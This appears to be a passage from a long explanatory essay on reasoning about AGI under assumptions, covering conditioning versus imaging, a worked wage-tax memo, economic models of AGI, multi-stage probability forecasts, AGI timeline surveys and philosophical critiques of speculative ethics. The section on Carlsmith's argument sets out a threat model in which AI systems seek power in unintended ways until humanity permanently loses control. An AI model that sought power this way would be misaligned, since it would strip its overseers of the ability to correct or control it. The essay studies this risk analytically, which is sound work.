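The two kinds of supposition can also give different answers about AGI. An analyst might want to know whether the companies that build AGI will face strict limits on large training runs. She thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will impose such limits, and she puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10% with them and 40% without them. Out of 100 possible futures, then, she expects AGI by 2035 in 5 of the 50 with limits and 20 of the 50 without.

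If the analyst supposes she has learned that AGI will arrive, she keeps only the 25 futures that contain it. Limits exist in 5 of them, so the chance of limits is 20%. If she instead supposes that an intervention brings AGI about, she adds it to every future that lacks it and changes as little else as possible. Limits then exist in 50 of the 100 futures, so the chance is still 50%. Philosophers call the first calculation conditioning and the second imaging. Both are valid, but an analyst who switches between them without noticing will contradict herself.

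The ministry wants to know what else to expect if Premise A comes true, so it needs to treat A as news. Someone deciding whether to fund a project that could make A true would need to treat A as an intervention, because her decision would not change the other factors that had made A likely or unlikely.

When the economists suppose A as news, they have to revise at least three other expectations:

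- *Investment.* AI companies probably kept spending heavily on chips and data centres until 2030. The economists therefore can't simply combine A with a forecast in which that spending collapsed in 2028. They would need to suppose that somebody found a much cheaper method.
- *Regulation.* No law stopped companies from selling these systems. This leaves open how far the law lets employers rely on them. A government could allow the sale of AI accountants and still require a qualified person to sign every set of accounts.
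- *The speed of research.* Much AI research is itself work at a computer, so systems that met Premise A could probably do a good part of it. The economists shouldn't assume that AI will stay at its 2030 level for the next five years.

If the cost of running a fixed workload keeps falling fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the 50 cents that an AI system costs per invoice in 2030 will be about a twentieth of a cent by the end of 2035. The $4 for a person to check the invoice will not fall that fast, so employers' savings will depend mostly on how much checking they still think is necessary.

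### From office tasks to tax receipts

The ministry wants to know whether it could lose a large part of its revenue from taxes on wages. The economists therefore try to derive the following:

> **Conclusion C:** Wage-tax receipts in 2035 are more than a tenth lower than in 2030, after inflation.

C depends on employers, workers and the government as well as on Premise A, so the economists add five premises, with figures invented for the example.

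| Subject | Added premise |
|---|---|
| Pay | Office tasks on the list account for 40% of all taxable pay, and AI can do the half of them that carries half of that pay |
| Adoption | Employers hand over almost none of this work before the end of 2030 and four-fifths of it by the start of 2035 |
| Re-employment | People who lose this work make up a quarter of the lost pay in other jobs |
| Wages | Pay per hour in all other work stays level after inflation |
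| Tax law | Rates and thresholds stay as enacted, and receipts change in proportion to pay |

Premise A says "most", so half is the smallest share they could use. The fall in taxable pay is then

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.12

or 12%. Receipts fall by the same proportion, so C follows. But the economists may assert only that *if A and the five added premises hold*, then C. To shorten this to "if A, then C", they would need evidence that each of the five would hold in a world where A was true.

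This is hardest for the premise about wages. After the fall, total pay is 88% of what it was. If pay per hour rose by 2.3% over the five years, the total would rise to 90% and C would be false. Real wages often grow faster than that. The ministry cannot take the figure from its usual forecast, because AI that met Premise A could push wages up by making other workers more productive, or down by displacing office staff, who would then compete for those workers' jobs.

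C also depends on the premise about adoption. If employers handed over less than two-thirds of the work, C would be false, even though AI could do all of it at no extra cost. The premise about tax law may not hold, because a government that saw its receipts falling would probably change the law. It is still sensible, because the ministry wants to know what would happen if it did nothing. The assumption that receipts fall in proportion to pay is a simplification. If office staff pay a higher rate of tax than average, receipts will fall by a larger percentage than pay does.

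### Two economic models that assume AGI

The memo's hardest step is from what machines can do to what people earn, and economists have built models of it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, people can do all the tasks, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises each year. Doing more of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

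Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. For the two that include AGI, they take the dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever reaching the end | They rise, as output grows by about 2% a year |
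| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. As machines become able to do more tasks, workers crowd into the tasks that are left. If there is enough capital, such as computers and robots, to do the automated tasks in large quantities, human labor for the remaining tasks stays scarce and well paid. If automation outpaces investment, some people end up doing tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns only as much as the capital that could replace her.

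The wage can collapse well before machines can do every task. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, and at that ratio labour stops being scarce once machines can do 4.6/5.6, or about 82%, of the tasks. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage is about 1.40 at the start and 0.50 after the collapse, a fall of nearly two-thirds.

It would be easy to cite this collapse in support of C, but the AGI scenarios assume much more than Premise A does. Their machines can eventually do every task, while Premise A covers most of one kind of work. In the memo, employers hand over only 16% of the work that people do, before counting any new jobs. The economists can put that figure into the equation for output, which simplifies with Korinek and Suh's parameters to

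Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

Y is output, Φ is the share of tasks that machines do, K is capital, L is labour, and A measures productivity (unrelated to Premise A). The wage is the output that one more unit of labour would add. Φ starts at 60.8%, and giving machines 16% of the remaining tasks raises it to 67.1%. If capital does not grow, total wages fall by about 9%, so C narrowly fails. About 11% more capital would restore wages to their starting level. Investors would have good reason to supply it, because the yearly return on capital, before depreciation, would rise from about 16% to 25%.

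The difference between 9% and 12% comes from what happens to displaced workers. In the model, they all find other work at once, though at lower wages. In the memo, they recover only a quarter of their lost pay, and other people's wages don't change. Neither assumption is realistic, but the comparison shows that the model's more dramatic scenarios can't be used to support the memo's conclusion.

Korinek and Suh do not say which scenario is most likely, and some of their results change when they extend the model. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as certain minerals, wages can collapse even though some tasks always remain for people. If society reserves enough jobs for people, as it might with priests and judges, wages can keep growing after machines can do everything. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the four scenarios, concludes that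 economic policy should be adaptive because the scenarios differ so starkly.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI can do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing, and that the total supply of computing grows without limit. He doesn't assume that machines do all the work, since some tasks may need so much computing that it is cheaper to leave them to people. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of his chapter, commend him for defining AGI in economic terms.

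He proves that in the long run people earn no more than the value of the computing that would replace them, and that labour's share of all income falls towards zero. This need not reduce the revenue from a tax on wages, because total pay can hold steady while total income grows. Suppose everyone's work together is worth 100 units of computing. If the economy also has 100 units of actual computing, people receive half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they receive 1%, but their pay is still worth 100 units.

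Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small but representative group of workers left the AGI economy and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they contributed in the AGI economy, total output would rise when they left. But he assumes that competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise output. The workers must therefore contribute, and earn, at least as much as before.

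This seems to contradict C, but the proof has two limits that matter to the ministry. It holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the group also needed land or machines, it would have to compete for them with firms that could use them to replace workers. This helps explain why wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, where people depend on capital from the start. The proof also compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing. Total wages in 2030 could already be well above that level, so they could fall by more than a tenth without contradicting the theorem.

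The two models therefore leave C open. Neither shows whether AGI will arrive or how anyone would build it, and neither derives tax receipts. They mainly help the ministry identify what it still needs to find out, especially how fast investment would respond and what else workers need to be productive.

### Changing the route

To find out whether the argument depends on how the systems are built, the economists can suppose that A comes true in a different way, recheck each added premise, and see whether C still follows.

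Restrepo's chapter contains a result of this kind. He compares two transitions that both end in AGI, one limited by computing and the other by algorithms. In the first, firms automate each kind of work gradually as they acquire enough computing, and total wages rise continuously. In the second, computing is plentiful, so firms automate each kind of work as soon as researchers find out how, and total wages can jump up or down. If tax law is fixed and tax receipts are proportional to wages, C would be false in the first transition and could be true in the second.

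For the memo, the economists could begin with systems descended from today's language models, which companies train separately on each kind of office task. These fit the original figures, and pay falls by 12%. They could then suppose that somebody discovers how to make a system that learns any job by doing it. Employers would have less to set up, so they might hand over 95% of the work. The system would also learn many of the jobs that displaced workers might otherwise move into, so those workers might recover only a tenth of their pay. The fall becomes

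0.40 × 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.17

and C survives easily.

Next they could suppose that the systems need so much computing that data centres can handle only half of the available work by 2035. Employers then hand over 50% of the work instead of 80%, pay falls by 7.5%, and C is false. This is compatible with Premise A, because any single employer could rent the system at human cost even if there were not enough capacity for all employers at once.

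The argument therefore depends on the route, but the economists don't have to choose one. In their premise, they can also assume that suppliers can meet all the demand at the stated price, which is the feature of the route that made the difference. The memo is then useful for any route with that feature, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Analysts can test C only against routes they can describe, so C could hold for three of them and still fail for a fourth they haven't described. It therefore helps to vary the things a new route could change, such as running costs, capacity, the speed of improvement and the number of suppliers. An economist can work out what happens if AI costs ten times as much to run without knowing what kind of machine would cost that much.

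### Rejecting the premise because of its conclusion

A reader can use a conditional to argue against its premise. If A leads to C and C is false, then A is false. This is the basis of indirect proof, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction* notes is common in informal mathematics. A reader who doesn't believe the fall in receipts would happen might therefore conclude that AI won't be able to do most office work by 2030.

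She would be concluding too quickly, because C follows from A together with five other premises. If C is false, at least one of the six is false, but she can't tell which from logic alone. She should give up the one with the least support, which here is probably the premise that other wages stay level.

When Korinek and Suh extend their model so that machines can also do research, output becomes infinite within a finite time once automation has gone far enough. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so some assumption has to go. It makes more sense to give up the extension's other assumptions than the one that machines can do research. For example, it assumes that nothing in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, limits production, and that capital never wears out. Restrepo also lets AGI do research, but he assumes that computing grows at a steady rate and that new ideas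 get harder to find. In his model, growth speeds up but output stays finite.

The reader also needs evidence against C that does not assume A is false. She might say that wage-tax receipts have never fallen by a tenth in five years. That is a fair reason to think such falls are rare, but the record comes entirely from years when no machine could do most office work, so it shows little about what would happen if one could. If she doubts C mainly because she doubts A, she can't use her doubt about C as a further reason to doubt A.

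She can reasonably reject A when C conflicts with something she knows independently and the other premises are more secure than A. Suppose a more ambitious memo assumed that AI will do all of a country's office work by the end of next year. If engineers' measurements showed that this would take twice as much electricity as the country could generate or import by then, she could reject the assumption without knowing anything else about AI. She would still have to check that the systems weren't about to become much more efficient, because her argument also relies on the measurements as a premise.

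## Putting numbers on steps nobody can specify

A minister who reads the memo will want to know how likely wage-tax receipts are to fall by more than a tenth, not only what follows from Premise A. To answer her, the economists need a probability for A, which depends partly on advances in AI that nobody can list in full. Forecasters often divide such a problem into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply the estimates.

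For three steps X, Y and Z, the rule is

P(X and Y and Z) = P(X) × P(Y|X) × P(Z|X and Y)

The second estimate assumes that X has happened, and the third assumes that both X and Y have. By a theorem of probability, multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all the steps happen, so anyone who disputes the result has to dispute the numbers or the choice of steps.

### Ten steps that multiply to 0.4%

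Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, apply the rule to ten steps. They wrote the paper for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI", take human cost to be $25 an hour, and require that the systems be in large-scale use by 2043. Neither author is a general sceptic. They think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100, and Sanders worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

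The right-hand column below shows what happens if a more hopeful reader changes only the first three estimates. Her numbers are invented.

| Step, supposing that the earlier ones succeed | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Hopeful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 95% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 80% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 60% |
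| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 60% |
| Industry greatly expands its output of chips and power | 46% | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% | 90% |
| No war derails progress | 70% | 70% |
| No pandemic derails it | 90% | 90% |
| No severe depression derails it | 95% | 95% |
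| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **4.7%** |

The contest's judges had estimated the chance at between about 10% and 45%. Even the hopeful reader's result is less than half their lowest figure.

The third step lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on the chips of 2023. Costs therefore had to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected better chips to cut costs 10- to 100-fold, and the rest would have to come from an AGI that needs far less computing than a brain. Since nobody knows how much computing an AGI needs, they gave an equal 10% chance to each of ten bands, running from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. They then added up the probabilities of the combinations of chips and computing needs that cost less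 than $25 an hour.

An even spread is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the estimate depends heavily on where the spread begins and ends. Moving all ten bands down by a factor of 100 would raise it from 16% to about 36%. With the original bands, combinations that cost exactly $25 have a probability of nearly 10%, and counting them as successes would raise the estimate to about 25%.

If the hopeful reader drops the robot step, her total rises from 4.7% to 7.9%, but she is then forecasting a different outcome. A system that does nearly all valuable work needs robots, because that work includes nursing and plumbing. Premise A covers only office tasks, so it doesn't require them. Dropping a step corrects a forecast only if the outcome being forecast doesn't require that step.

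The last five steps are events that could stop the work, and the chance of avoiding all of them is only 38%. Here the order of the steps matters. Suppose that the five technical steps have all succeeded by 2043. Factories are then already making enough chips, so a war that would have closed those factories either didn't happen or did little harm. Given that success, the chance that no war derailed progress should be close to 100%. (Regulation is different, because a government can ban a system that is ready to use.)

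The 70% for war makes more sense if war comes earlier in the order, while AGI exists but is still very expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seem to have this in mind when they suggest that Russia might lash out on learning that the United States had invented AGI. But then the estimates for cheap computing and mass production have to be conditional on no such war having occurred, which should make them higher. They acknowledge in a note that a different order might suit some steps. The order could matter a good deal. Without the five derailment steps or robots, the hopeful reader's total would be 21%.

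### How the early steps have fared

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 60% estimate for algorithms partly on slow progress in walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm that has 302 neurons. They collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars, of which 27 had proved too optimistic and four were for dates that had not yet arrived. They concluded that something fundamental was missing and that nobody could say clearly what it was.

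Systems have since solved research-level mathematics problems, learned unfamiliar games and completed longer software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026 the best model could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. By 8 May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The institute's expert panel had expected about 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

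It is harder to say how much this helps AI research itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures, Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that AI doubles the speed of coding at the leading companies. The estimates he cites vary widely. METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times in a survey, but Kokotajlo thinks they probably exaggerate.

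All this supports a figure above 60% for the first step. Whether it supports 95% depends on how hard the remaining problems are, especially continual learning.

The second step rests on an argument about time. People take 20 to 30 years to learn some skilled jobs, largely by trying things one after another. A cook who learns from each soufflé before baking the next can't finish a hundred any sooner by thinking faster. If AGI had to learn this way, it would not be ready by 2043 even if the algorithms already existed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggested that simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies learning in parallel might avoid this delay. The results in mathematics and games are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about work that a computer cannot check.

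The third step's estimate for chips may have been too cautious. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders projected that computing per dollar would improve 38-fold over 15 years if the existing pace held, and they expected that pace to slow. Genewein and colleagues estimate an improvement of 1.5-fold a year, which would give about 440-fold over 15 years. But there is more uncertainty about how much computing AGI needs. That uncertainty has hardly changed, and it will probably remain large until somebody builds AGI.

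### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for a common misuse of this kind of calculation. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his account of it, which describes three errors:

1. People multiply unconditional probabilities, or fail to change their minds enough when they suppose that the earlier steps have succeeded.
2. They treat every step as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome.
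3. They avoid very high and very low probabilities, so a longer list of steps produces a lower answer.

Yudkowsky's example of the first error is an article by the statistician Nate Silver about the stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. Silver probably pictured Trump in the later stages as the same weak candidate he had seemed at the start. But a candidate who has made it to March is evidently stronger than he seemed, so he is more likely to survive April.

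The effect can be large. Suppose that a project has five steps and that the field is either healthy or stuck, with equal probability. In a healthy field each step has a 95% chance of success, and in a stuck one each has a 45% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of field it is should give any single step 70%. If she multiplies five of these, she gets 17%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.95<sup>5</sup> + 0.5 × 0.45<sup>5</sup> ≈ 40%

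because each success is evidence that the field is healthy. Her estimates for the five steps should have been 70%, 79%, 86%, 90% and 93%. The product rule gives 40% too when she uses those numbers.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem and say that they avoided it. For example, they estimate the expansion of chip production assuming that AGI has become cheap to run, and say that their estimate would otherwise have been much lower. They also increase their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because AGI would alarm governments. Readers can't easily check whether these adjustments are large enough. If AGI costs less than $25 an hour, then by their own reasoning it almost certainly needs far less computing than a brain, so the world would need far fewer chips. A reader could then reasonably put the probability of making enough chips above their 46%.

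*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* may also count some difficulties twice. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter asked what its 60% probability for algorithms covered. The paper's evidence for that figure includes the ways that complicated projects go wrong in practice, but later steps allow separately for slow learning and high costs. If the same 30% risk appears in two steps, a 70% chance of success becomes 49%.

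The third error concerns the numbers people are comfortable writing down. Ten steps at 90% each give

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35%

and ten at 99% each give about 90%. Most people have no reliable sense of whether an unfamiliar step is 90% or 99% likely, yet the total depends on it. Someone who thinks that transformative AGI by 2043 is as likely as not would have to average about 93% over the ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The bias runs the other way when somebody tells the steps as a story, since experiments have found that people often judge a detailed account likelier than one of its parts.

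Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing a person's body or brain at death in the hope of reviving the person later. Kaufman replied that he had made each estimate on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society able to scan the brain would probably have very cheap computers. He put the chance of physical revival, as opposed to simulation, below 0.1%. He accepted that people find it hard to revise their views fully when they imagine several surprising successes, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

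Kaufman also defends the method in general. Businesses use it to predict how many people will see an advertisement, visit the site and buy something, and he says it works much better than guessing the final number directly. This is a good argument for the arithmetic, but a business can measure each stage on thousands of customers, whereas nobody has seen the steps to AGI happen.

A forecaster can also account for unlisted steps by adding one called "nothing else goes wrong", but she has little basis for its probability. The first version of Kaufman's cryonics estimate had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. AI Futures instead adjusts for omissions after running its model. One of its earlier models gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unnoticed mistakes, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines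 Update* he says that 2030 now looks closer to the truth. His adjustment was also a guess, but readers could see its size and substitute their own.

### Six premises about catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the same method to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The first premise is that it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that can make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy. Each of the other five premises is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

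| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
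| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

Carlsmith assigns the first premise a probability of 65%, based on his own view of AI progress and other people's forecasts. This single number covers every engineering step, so he doesn't have to list steps nobody can specify. But as he points out, an argument with few premises can obscure how many things have to happen. A reader who disagrees with the 65% can replace it. The probabilities of the other five premises multiply to about 8%, which is the risk on his numbers if such systems do become possible.

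Carlsmith treats the 5% as a lower bound. The catastrophe could occur even if one of the premises were false, for example if a company released a dangerous system by accident, or built one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also restated the argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well, to see whether the framing affected his answers.

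By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the premises are enough to produce this increase. If the first five went from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46%, the product would be 10.4%. He calls the numbers unstable and says people should hold them very lightly. They are still useful, because two people who disagree about the total can use them to find out which premise they disagree about.

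### Conditional forecasts that look unconditional

Eleven members of Samotsvety Forecasting gave a combined estimate of 38% for the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, assuming that somebody develops AGI by 2070. Carlsmith's comparable figure is 8%, rather than the 5% he gives without that assumption, though the definitions still differ. The individual Samotsvety estimates ranged from 4% to 98% under this assumption, so it is far from the only reason for disagreement.

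Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are easy to misread in the same way. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

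A headline might say that experts expect AGI by 2050, which readers will take to mean that they think it at least as likely as not. But the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

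If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

These figures are approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 70% and 30% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the experts' overall estimates for 2050 are 30%, 56% and about 29%, which have a median of 30%. Getting the right figure requires multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

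The question was also about whether the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could differ from whether it does. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected a similar mistake in an earlier report after a critic showed that it had mishandled a question framed in terms of later judgments.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author at AI Futures use a different condition, forecasting when AI milestones will arrive if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example if governments don't act to slow it. They admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been clear about this. Their supporting material implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had been assuming there would be none.

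One of their milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In a simple version of their model, the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months until coding is 20 times as fast as without AI. From Kokotajlo's guess of a twofold speed-up in August 2026, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. Starting from METR's lowest figure, 1.04, gives spring 2030. Neither date allows for a law, a shortage of public support or a company's decision to wait, so a plain forecast also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

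The forecasts also change often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their dates for AGI during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable.

### The chance that receipts fall

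None of these forecasts gives the ministry a probability for Premise A. The institute's panel considered a much wider range of work and allowed a much higher cost, and AI Futures was forecasting programming, so the economists have to make their own estimate. The values below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | AI does most computer-based office tasks at or below human cost by the end of 2030 | 0.30 |
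| P(C\|A) | Receipts fall by more than a tenth between 2030 and 2035, supposing that A is true | 0.80 |
| P(C\|not A) | Receipts fall by that much, supposing that A is false | 0.05 |

The *law of total probability* combines them. C can happen with A or without it, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A)

In Maria's case, the evenings without a train contribute 4% and the other evenings 6%, which add up to her 10% chance of taking a taxi. For the ministry,

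P(C) = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.24 + 0.035 = 0.275

so the chance of the fall is 27.5%.

If the memo mentions only the 80%, the minister may think that a large fall is likely. If the economists just multiply 0.30 by 0.80, they get 24%, which is the chance that A and C both happen and leaves out every other cause of a fall, such as a deep recession. Without an estimate of how likely C is if A doesn't happen, they know only that P(C) lies between 0.24, if C never happens without A, and 0.94, if it always does. The minister therefore can't learn how likely C is from an analysis that considers only what would follow from A, however good it is.

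The third value is often the easiest to estimate, because A has been false in every past year. Suppose the ministry has records for 18 separate five-year periods, and receipts didn't fall by a tenth in any of them. Laplace's simple rule for such cases adds one to the number of falls and two to the number of periods, then divides the first by the second, which gives 1/20, or 5%. The true figure might be somewhat higher, since A would also be false if AI did 45% of office work, and the records include no period like that.

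The 80% is much less secure. The economists needed five added premises to get from A to C. If each had an 80% chance given A and the ones before it, the probability of all five given A would be about 33%. Like Carlsmith's 5%, this is a lower bound, because the premises are sufficient for C but not necessary. Receipts could fall just as far if fewer employers adopted AI but displaced workers found less new work. But C could also fairly easily be false, since a 2.3% rise in other workers' pay was enough to make it so. If the economists lowered P(C|A) to 0.50, P(C) would fall from 27.5% to 18.5%.

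Readers who accept both conditional values can put in their own probability for A:

| Reader | P(A) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.02 | 6.5% |
| Ministry | 0.30 | 27.5% |
| Enthusiast | 0.70 | 57.5% |

About three-quarters of the sceptic's 6.5% comes from causes unrelated to Premise A, so she would learn more from a better study of recessions than from a better forecast of AI. For the enthusiast, nearly all of the risk comes through A, so it matters much more to him whether the 80% is right. How large P(C) has to be before the ministry should prepare depends on what preparing would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

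## How an assumed premise comes to be believed, and how to prevent it

The ministry's economists gave Premise A a 30% chance, but an official who spends an hour reading their memo, or an economist who spends six months writing it, may come away expecting AI to do most office work by 2030. The memo contains no evidence for A, because its whole analysis assumes A. Philosophers complained about this kind of drift from assumption to belief long before it affected arguments about AGI, and psychologists have measured parts of it.

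### From "if" to "then"

In 2007 many ethicists were debating what nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, might do to human beings. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused both sides of relying on a faulty kind of sentence. It starts with a development that is only possible and ends with a consequence that needs attention now, by which point the development seems inevitable.

His clearest example is immortality. He accepts that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some people shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. The original conditional requires nothing of anyone today, while the shortened version obliges people to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

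Nordmann objects that such arguments depend on sleight of hand, waste ethical concern, and raise questions nobody can make sense of.

One trick is to treat "if present trends continue" as an assurance that they will. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words. The devices had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. That date was too early but not absurd. In 2023 Stanford researchers reported an implant that decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation.

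Another is to reverse the burden of proof. Nordmann's example is a 2006 essay on human-level AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom thought that assuming such AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objects that this treats uncertainty as if it made the two sides equally probable. He is right that we learn very little about how likely something is from the fact that nobody has ruled it out. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, and the progress of the last few years has made that look like good advice.

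The charge of waste depends on the idea that ethical concern is scarce. Nordmann says that ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts while neglecting deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes were already altering patients' movements and moods.

The charge of unintelligibility is that we cannot imagine ourselves as other than we are, so we have no standpoint from which to judge an "enhanced" humanity. Nordmann wonders whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start beating each other up. The charge has some force against questions about what a mind far beyond ours would value, but none against Premise A, because any official can understand what it would mean for software to process an invoice for 50 cents.

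Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. He says the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it, without anyone calling for an ethics of life under water.

### When a remote possibility deserves attention

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, whether or not it is current or likely. She said that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She also argued that a very unlikely event can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. Her example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator then under construction, would destroy the Earth. If the chance had been one in a million, the expected loss among the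 6.7 billion people then alive would have been 6,700 lives.

Hansson (2020), in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, quotes this example and points out that particles with at least as much energy as the collider's strike the Earth from space all the time. The Earth has survived them, so physicists had good reason to dismiss the fear. He calls arguments like the one behind this fear "mere possibility arguments", because they draw a conclusion only from the fact that an action *may* have some consequence.

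Hansson does not reject all of them. If a visitor to a weapons factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun, "it may be loaded" is reason enough to stop him. But people can invent such arguments without limit on both sides of any question. Developing a new drug might have lethal effects that nobody foresees, and so might deciding not to develop it. People with money or strong feelings will publicise the possibilities that suit them, so the selection looks one-sided.

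His remedy is to check whether the data support the claim and whether anyone has proposed a plausible mechanism. Antivaccination activists claim that the MMR vaccine may cause autism, but studies have found that autism is no more common among vaccinated children, and nobody has plausibly explained how the vaccine could cause it. It therefore makes no more sense to act on this possibility than on the possibility that strawberry ice cream causes autism.

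Premise A does better on such a test. AI systems already do some office tasks, their costs have been falling, and companies are spending heavily to extend what they can do. These facts don't make A likely, but they give much more reason to believe it than the mere fact that it is possible. There is much less support for the claim that AGI will cure ageing within a decade.

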